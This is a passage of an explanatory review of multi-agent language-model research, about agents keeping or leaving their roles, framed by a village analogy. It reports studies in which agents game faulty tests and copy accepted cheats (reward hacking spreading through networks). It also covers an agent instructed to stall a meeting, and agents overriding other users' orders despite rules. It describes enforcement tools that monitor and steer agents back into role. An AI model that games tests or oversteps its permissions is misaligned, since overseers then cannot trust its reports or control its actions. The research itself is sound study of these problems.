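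The coders didn't abandon their roles. They kept to their parts of the job, and nobody's part included the patients. The patients' need was the same whether one agent or nine built the software, but it didn't make the team check its work, whereas assigning the duty to someone usually did. In the village, the miller, the baker and the shopkeeper could each see mould in the flour and carry on, because each had done its own job correctly.

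### Conformity and duplicated effort

Other studies use similar terms for different problems. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) showed models a wrong conclusion from up to five simulated colleagues. GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, fell from 100% alone to 43% with two colleagues, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected by any number. Shehata and Li call this loafing, but in one setting the models' reasoning was valid 68% of the time and their final answers were right only 23% of the time. An agent that works out the right answer and then gives the group's wrong one is conforming, not leaving the work to others.

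A fall in output per agent isn't evidence of loafing either. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits the efficiency of each member of a group of N debating agents with the formula

R(N) = N^(t − 1),

and finds that t is at most 0.13, compared with 0.49 to 0.90 in three studies of human groups. At t = 0.13, each of five agents is about 25% as productive as one agent alone, so the five together achieve only about 1.2 times as much. The likely reason is that their answers are highly correlated. Five agents with the same idea add little to one, however hard each of them works, and the paper makes no claim of social loafing.

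### Conduct that spreads

Agents also learn from each other which duties they can skip. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to cheat the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent that cheated was neglecting its job in the usual way, by handing in work that looked finished.

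The agents in teams could read a shared record of what their colleagues had submitted. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, from four separate experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
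| An accepted cheat | 94% |

A single accepted cheat also raised the rate in other models, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating can also start without an example. When teams began with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that gave no permission to cheat but stated that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

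Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%.

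The spread of cheating had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect depended on the conversation history.

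Nobody has tested whether abandonment spreads like this. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, or they may learn from the cheat a method that works. The first explanation might apply to a farmer that walks out of its field, but the second wouldn't, since leaving takes no special technique. If the first does apply, paying the absent farmer anyway would be more dangerous to the village than the absence itself, because the others would see that leaving is acceptable.

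The timing of objections would also matter. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of Vaid's agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

### One agent that stalls the rest

An agent can bring a group to a halt even if nobody copies it. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had a professor's agent arrange a staff meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants. In some runs, one assistant's agent had instructions to stall. It replied promptly every time but always had an excuse for why its assistant couldn't come. With all the agents in a group chat, these are the numbers of meetings booked in ten runs:

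| Professor's agent | Assistants | All honest | One stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The assistants' agents all ran on GPT-5.4. The exact numbers are uncertain because each setting had only ten runs, but the drop for GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance. Chugh and colleagues found that the task did not specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. GPT-5.4 often booked a time and then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected. Claude often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide.

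The group depended on the stalling agent mainly because nobody had told the group it could proceed without one member. A rule that four of the five members were enough would have removed most of that dependence. The stalling agent would also score well on several measures of role-keeping, since it was never absent and answered every message. An agent that disappeared might have done less harm, if the others had noticed and continued without it.

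Honest agents can waste each other's time too. With GPT-5.4 on both sides and a separate conversation for each contact, the agents exchanged 162 messages on average when arranging a meeting between one student and the professor. They usually kept thanking each other after they had booked the meeting.

### Testing need by itself

No published experiment appears to vary dependence while holding everything else fixed. The closest is probably *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), which gave agents separate tasks, some of them impossible without a colleague's help. Colleagues helped outside the normal procedure in 86% of tasks when they had 15 turns, in none when they had four, and in 87% when they had four turns and an instruction to help. The need was the same in all three cases, so need alone didn't determine whether colleagues helped. But helping wasn't their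 job, and agents might respond differently when others depend on the job they were assigned.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) varies something close to dependence by changing whether an agent or another system is responsible for an unfinished step, but it measures what the agent reports about progress, not whether the work gets done. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of classic psychology experiments, leaves bystander tests with several agents for future work.

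A direct test could use a farmer, a baker and a recurring temptation, such as invitations to help with a festival. Researchers would vary three things independently:

- *Reliance.* In half the runs, the baker has no wheat except the farmer's. In the other half, a hidden storehouse supplies everything the baker needs.
- *Knowledge.* Half the farmers have a sentence in their role specification stating that the baker depends on their wheat. The others have a sentence of the same length about the soil.
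- *A substitute.* In half the runs, the farmer can see a second farmer who is able to take over the field. In the other half, there is nobody else.

This makes eight combinations. In some of them the farmer's information would be false, to separate the effect of being needed from the effect of believing it is needed. The baker would not speak to the farmer at first, so that the effect of requests isn't confused with the effect of need.

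| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Farmers who know against those who don't, with no substitute | Whether an agent stays because it believes others need it |
| The same comparison, with a substitute | Whether a possible stand-in weakens that effect |
| Real reliance against none, among farmers who don't know | Whether information is leaking |

The last comparison checks the experiment. The farmer shouldn't respond to a need it can't detect. If it does, it has found out about the need in some other way, perhaps by seeing an empty bakery.

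Researchers would measure how many farmers abandon the field for at least a day and how much of the baker's need goes unmet. A substitute farmer could make the supply worse, because each farmer might expect the other to do the work. The usual case for backups assumes that having one doesn't change how anyone behaves. Suppose that a lone farmer is absent 10% of the time. If two farmers were each independently absent 40% of the time, the field would be empty 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The substitute helps only if each farmer is absent less than √0.10, or about 32%, of the time.

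The test would need more runs than most simulated societies have had. Researchers would need about 120 runs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in abandonment from 30% to 15%. They would need more than twice as many runs in each of four groups to detect that a substitute cancels that fall. A village of three agents and one field would be small enough to make this practical. They should also use several models, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna responded so differently to the same record of cheating.

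Asking the farmers whether they feel responsible would be a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents' statements about who was responsible for a joint decision bore little relation to how they had behaved.

A second round could have the baker ask the farmer to stay. In half the runs it would say that it needs the wheat, and in the other half it would give no reason. If both requests worked equally well, that would suggest Olivia kept farming because the villagers asked her to, and that their hunger had little effect.

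## Whether agents should be held to their roles or free to leave them

Some developers have built software that corrects agents when they stray from their roles. Other researchers worry that agents will stick to their roles when they ought to do something else. The two groups have mostly tested different situations, so their results conflict less than their recommendations do.

### Rewriting a message before colleagues see it

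The case for enforcement begins with authority. Maliha and colleagues point out that a message can be sensible and still come from an agent with no right to act on it. If an executor marks a request as approved, later agents will treat it as approved, whether or not anyone checked it. ATC, the system behind their role-drift energy score, therefore stands between each agent and the team's shared conversation. It handles a message in four steps:

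1. It converts the message into a vector and scores it for drift.
2. It calculates a target, which is the nearest vector that fits the agent's role.
3. A model rewrites the message to fit the target while keeping its original intent.
4. ATC scores the new version before releasing it.

The target is the vector z′, within the role's own directions, that minimises

‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²,

where z is the original message, Qz′ is the part of z′ that overlaps with other roles, and λ sets the penalty for overlap.

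Suppose a verifier's message checks a result, cites evidence and plans the next step, with strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 in three perpendicular directions. Checking belongs only to the verifier, citing belongs to both the verifier and the retriever, and planning belongs to the planner. The target keeps checking at 0.5 and drops planning to zero. For citing, the target is the value of c that minimises (c − 0.5)² + λc², which is c = 0.5 / (1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, citing falls to 0.33, and with λ = 2 it falls to 0.17. A strong penalty therefore suppresses citing, even though it is part of the verifier's job, because it is also part of the retriever's.

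With ten agents on one model, ATC completed 74.6% of the tasks in EntCollabBench, the simulated company, compared with 61.3% for role prompts alone and 68.1% for a workflow with a fixed order of communication. A team of 12 agents on several models shows how the strength of enforcement matters:

| Correction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| A firm reminder of the role | 62.9% |
| Nearest in-role target, no penalty for overlap (λ = 0) | 71.3% |
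| Moderate penalty (λ = 0.5) | 76.4% |
| Strong penalty (λ = 2) | 73.6% |
| No overlap allowed | 69.8% |

Beyond a moderate level, stricter enforcement made the team worse at its work. In the audit of turns where roles legitimately overlapped, the share of harmful corrections rose from 5.6% to 18.4% as λ increased from 0.5 to 2.

Enforcement can also be selective. When ATC rewrote only the quarter of messages with the highest drift scores, the team completed 71.3% of tasks, achieving about 70% of the gain from full correction over role prompts alone. Full correction used 14% more tokens than role prompts alone and took a third longer.

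Rewriting seems to be only part of the explanation, because teams using a version of ATC without the rewriting step still completed 69.7% of tasks, ten percentage points more than teams using role prompts. Maliha and colleagues say this version detects drift without reliably correcting it, but detection alone shouldn't help a team that never receives a corrected message.

### Steering the model while it writes

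Yang and colleagues intervene earlier, inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. For each role, the researchers ran the same subtasks with and without the role instruction and averaged the difference in activations at one layer. Adding this average, called a steering vector (v), to the activations should act like a stronger role instruction.

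They also trained a small detector on examples of agents keeping to their roles and overstepping them. As an agent writes each token, the detector estimates the probability p that it is overstepping, and the software changes the activations h to

h + αpv.

For Qwen2.5-7B, α was 1.2. The software therefore adds 1.08v when p is 0.9 but only 0.06v when p is 0.05, which hardly disturbs an agent that is doing its own job. For the code reviewer that wrote a new version of the program, the estimate began to rise before any code appeared, which would have given the software time to act.

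The comparison below covers ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B. In the regeneration method, GPT-4o checks each reply and makes the agent try again if the agent overstepped its role. Fine-tuning trains the model on 800 examples of good conduct for each role.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Program quality (0–1) | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 |
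| Regeneration | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 |
| Steering scaled by the detector | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 |
| Steering at a fixed strength | 5.92% | 0.821 | 207 |

Regeneration was the slowest method because the agent wrote a full reply before GPT-4o rejected it. GPT-4o judged replies by the same criteria as the final scoring, so most of the remaining overstepping probably came from agents that overstepped again on their second attempt.

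Fixed-strength steering produced the least overstepping but not the best programs. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes turned the output of agents already in role into meaningless text. A team therefore can't choose its level of enforcement by minimising overstepping alone. The finding doesn't show that some of the prevented overstepping was useful, though, because the meaningless text was a technical side effect of steering.

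Steering also needs access to the model's internals, which developers usually have only for open-weight models. ATC needs only the messages, so it also works with models that developers reach through an API. But it makes more model calls, and somebody has to write a contract for every role.

### Resuming a job from files

An agent can also fail at its role by forgetting what it did the last time it had that role. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a team of agents that builds and tests machine-learning systems over 24 hours. An orchestrator calls on specialists to read the research paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. Each call starts a specialist afresh, so it must recover its own earlier work. Chen and colleagues call this role continuity.

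The specialists recover that work from shared files. Some files are logs that agents can only add to, such as records of failed experiments. Others, such as plans, have a current version and a history. Each specialist first receives a short map of the files and then opens the ones it needs.

With GLM-5 as the model, removing this system lowered the score on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate research papers, by 6.41 points to about 27. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the share of entries good enough for a medal fell by 31.82 percentage points to 50%. Most entries were still valid without the files, but they improved less later on, when a specialist needs to know what it has already tried.

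These files don't stop an agent from overstepping, but they help it persist in its job and help other agents cover for it. An AiScientist specialist returning to its job is in effect taking over from a predecessor that left good notes, and a substitute with the same instructions could read those notes too. In the village, a written list of the sacks the miller had checked would help the miller resume work or the baker stand in.

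### Goals that should change

Altera's most single-minded agents failed at shared tasks with changing goals, and the company drew the wider lesson that optimising one aspect of a society can make another worse. Robert Yang described much the same problem with agents that ran off when the public tried them. According to BBC Science Focus, the company concluded that people wanted assistants that did what they asked quickly and reliably, and it turned to specialist agents, such as one for spreadsheets.

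In both of Altera's observations, an agent kept its own goal when somebody else needed it to change, though the first seems to support flexibility and the second obedience. Neither case involved an agent leaving an assigned job. An agent can change its goal without leaving its job, as when a builder drops its plan for a tower to repair a neighbour's roof.

In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue more generally against perfect role-keeping. They imagine a standard model of how innovations spread, with language model agents in place of the usual simple ones. One agent, Stony, is a cautious traditionalist. Stony's role is too weak if another agent can talk it into adopting a new technology by inventing a shared memory of how well it worked. The role is too strong if Stony refuses forever, whatever its neighbours adopt and however much evidence builds up, because the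 simulated society then can't change as real ones do.

This is a thought experiment with no simulation, and Stony's role is closer to a persona than to a job, so the argument applies only partly to jobs. A village needs its miller to stop milling if the farmers switch from wheat to potatoes, but it doesn't need the miller to grow bored of the work. Zeng and colleagues also want every change of attitude to have a traceable cause in the agent's conversations or reflections. That standard is useful for jobs too, because it distinguishes a miller that left when the wheat ran out from one that left for no clear reason.

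### Breaking a rule in a fire

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, tested whether agents can break a rule when they should and keep it when they shouldn't. They rebuilt Smallville with streets, traffic lights and police officers. Before an agent breaks a rule, a language model scores from 1 to 100 how legitimate that would be, using three criteria:

- *Necessity*: would following the rule cause real harm?
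- *Proportionality*: is this the smallest violation that would work?
- *No alternative*: is there a lawful way to get the same result?

If the score is below a threshold set by the agent's personality, the agent must obey. In one scenario, a fire breaks out in a café and agents have to cross against a red light to escape. In another, officers tell fleeing agents to hold back. In a third, an agent late for a meeting sees other pedestrians jaywalk. These are the results with GPT-4o:

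| Behaviour | PAVE | PAVE without the legitimacy threshold | Smallville's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed against the light to escape the fire | 81% | – | 12% |
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed the officers | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Jaywalked when late | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The Smallville agents showed both kinds of failure. Some queued at the red light while the café burned, and others copied jaywalkers for no good reason. Yehia and colleagues trace the first failure to the importance score that Smallville gives each memory. The scoring prompt gives a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of important events, and the model scored the fire at only about 29 out of 100, in the same range as a red light, so the agents carried on with their plans for the day. A Smallville guard might stay at its post during a fire because the software never marked the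 fire as urgent, and someone who measured only role persistence would record this as a success.

PAVE's agents also went back to obeying the rules about four time steps after leaving the area of the fire. Those that walked through the same junction the next day broke the rules 3% to 8% of the time.

The experiment is a limited guide to how agents treat jobs. A traffic rule isn't a duty that others rely on for their work, and an agent fleeing a fire doesn't have to consider whether someone else could act in its place. The prompt also supplied the three criteria, so the results show that a model can apply a written exception, but not that it would think of one itself. The study counts obeying an officer as correct but doesn't test cases where the officer is mistaken or fake.

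### Covering for a colleague

If agents reliably covered for each other, leaving a role would do less harm. Researchers who study human teams call this kind of cover backup behaviour. *Boosting Team Modeling through Tempo-Relational Representation Learning* (2025) describes a well-known model in which backup depends on leadership, a shared understanding of the work, members watching each other's performance and a commitment to the team. *TeamMedAgents* (2025) turns parts of the same model into prompts and tracking software for agents that answer medical questions.

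Without such support, agents seem to rarely cover for a missing one. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven models in a group chat to plan a project, along with an eighth that its provider had retired and could only return an error notice. Nobody told the others what to do about it. The models reacted 13 times, all in six of the 21 runs. Eight times they only noted the absence, twice a model took over the missing model's tasks, and three times they shared the tasks out. The missing model's work was therefore covered in at most five runs.

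El Kandoussi concludes that groups of models have some built-in tolerance for failures. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the response appeared in fewer than a quarter of runs. The study may also understate what agents would do at work, because none of the models had a role and the missing model may have had no tasks to take over.

The kitchen experiment suggests that noticing a problem isn't enough, because agents can't cover for missing work until they know what is missing. Heo and colleagues' teams nearly always named the misbehaving cook, but their output recovered clearly only when the cook was breaking promises. In 61% of those episodes, at least one message both named the cook and described what was wrong. When the cook left food in awkward places, teams named it even more often, but only 31% of episodes had such a message. In many of these episodes, teammates repeated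 the same request without adding information.

A departing agent could supply that information by giving notice, but a rule may not be enough to make it do so. In *Worse Together* (2026), each agent ordered food for its own user from a shared basket. House rules told the agents not to change another user's items until that user's agent had messaged them. With the rules in the prompt, agents still overrode another user's choices in 73% of episodes with Claude Opus 5 and 58% with Claude Sonnet 5, and more than 90% of these edits came before any message from the other user's agent. The rules raised the rate at which teams kept to users' requests from 44% to 58% with Opus 5, but a single coordinator reached 88%. A rule about giving notice might fail in the same way, so the software may have to stop an agent from leaving until it has warned the agents that depend on it.

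Knowing when a replaced agent can return to its job is a separate difficulty. *MeshHeal* (2026), which deals with networks of agents that can degrade without visibly failing, points out that once a network routes work around an agent, it gets no new evidence that the agent has recovered. For example, a village that sends all its wheat to a substitute miller may never learn that the original miller can work again. One answer is to send the original miller a little wheat now and then and check the flour.

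*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) cites research on human teams about the "legitimacy of need", which concerns when a colleague deserves help. An agent that covers for every colleague who asks may neglect its own job to do work that the colleague could have managed alone.

### Duties and methods

Much of the conflict disappears if we separate a duty from the method of carrying it out. "Keep the grain safe" is a duty, and "stand at the granary door" is a method. A guard that walks round the back to investigate a noise is still doing its duty, even though it has left the door. If a developer writes only the method into the role specification, any software that enforces the specification will send the guard back to the door.

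The same goes for how an agent leaves. If the miller tells the baker a day ahead, leaves notes and arranges for somebody to run the mill, the village gets its bread, but it may get none if the miller leaves for just as long without warning. Enforcement could therefore cover how agents leave as well as whether they do their jobs. An agent would be free to leave as long as it gave notice, handed over its work and came back when the reason for leaving had passed. Agents in *Worse Together* often ignored the rule to wait for a colleague's message, so software might need to enforce at least the requirement to give notice.

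Some conflict remains in emergencies, when an agent has no time to arrange cover and must judge for itself whether to leave. Any exception that lets an agent leave for a good reason also gives others a way to lure it away with a false one, much as forged board papers fooled the newsroom shopkeeper's manager.

### An example: a guard sees a fire

A guard is watching a granary when it sees smoke at the bakery. The numbers here are invented. As before, thieves arrive once every ten days on average and need half an hour to break the lock. The guard would take two hours to put out the fire and return, so a thief who arrived in the first hour and a half would succeed. The chance of this is about 1.5/240, or 0.6%. A theft would mean losing 200 sacks of grain, so the expected loss from leaving is about 1.25 sacks.

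If nobody fights the fire, the village loses goods worth 100 sacks, and any one agent is enough to put it out. The guard should go if

(chance that nobody else acts) × 100 > 1.25.

Suppose that each of the other villagers who can see the smoke has an independent 50% chance of acting:

| Others who can see the smoke | Chance that nobody else acts | Expected saving if the guard goes | Best choice |
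|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 sacks | Go |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5 sacks | Go |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.6 sacks | Go |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.8 sacks | Stay |

The guard can leave the fire to the seven others watching if they choose independently, but agents that share a model may all make the same choice. If there is a 10% chance that every other villager assumes somebody else will act, there is at least a 10% chance that nobody will act unless the guard does. The guard should therefore go, however many others are watching.

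If every agent at a post reasons this way, they all run to the bakery and leave every post empty. Shouting first takes almost no effort and solves much of this problem. The guard can stay if another villager answers that it is already on its way. If nobody answers, the guard can go, and somebody nearby may have heard that the granary needs watching.

The thieves may also have lit the fire to draw the guard away, in which case leaving makes the theft certain. If d is the chance of this, the expected cost of leaving becomes

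200d + 1.25(1 − d).

A guard on its own should still leave to help with the fire unless its suspicion, d, is above about 50%. If there are three others who might act independently, a suspicion of 6% is enough to make staying better. Neither an instruction never to leave nor an instruction always to help in a fire would be right in both cases.

### Cases that the enforcement studies leave out

None of the enforcement studies tests a case where an agent should leave its role on its own judgement. ATC comes closest because it audits overlapping roles, but a verifier that cites evidence is still doing its own job.

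Maliha and colleagues also ran three stress tests. In the first, an agent receives a prompt to do another agent's work. In the second, a correct result passes through an agent that has no authority to act on it. In the third, the team revises an earlier decision, and agents have to respect the new division of labour. ATC completed 68% to 72% of the tasks in these tests, at least 12 points more than the best rival method. This is good evidence that ATC helps agents resist being drawn out of their roles. Only the third test involves a change of duties, and the agents receive that change as an instruction.

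Yang and colleagues' judge counts oversteps regardless of whether they helped, so a reviewer that fixed a fatal bug after the programmer had failed would count the same as one that interfered with good code. Their steering vector strengthens whatever is in the role instruction, so it might also strengthen a written exception for emergencies. The detector would be a bigger obstacle to such an exception, because its training examples treat every crossing into another agent's role as overstepping. In AiScientist, the orchestrator decides which specialist works next, so a specialist has little opportunity to leave its role.

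The reported gains therefore come from teams in which every agent was available and staying in role was nearly always right. In its own example, ATC rewrote the executor's message about marking a request as approved to say that the executor would wait for the memory-writer to update the record and the verifier to confirm the approval. Waiting is right if both of those agents are working, but if the memory-writer has crashed, the executor will wait indefinitely.

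Researchers could test this by shutting down the memory-writer partway through half the runs, after the verifier has confirmed the approval. They would count how often the executor updates the record while the memory-writer is available, and how often it fails to update the record once the memory-writer is gone. *PAVE* measured both kinds of error for traffic rules. If ATC reduced the first error but increased the second, its contracts would need a clause naming a deputy for each job and stating when the deputy may step in.
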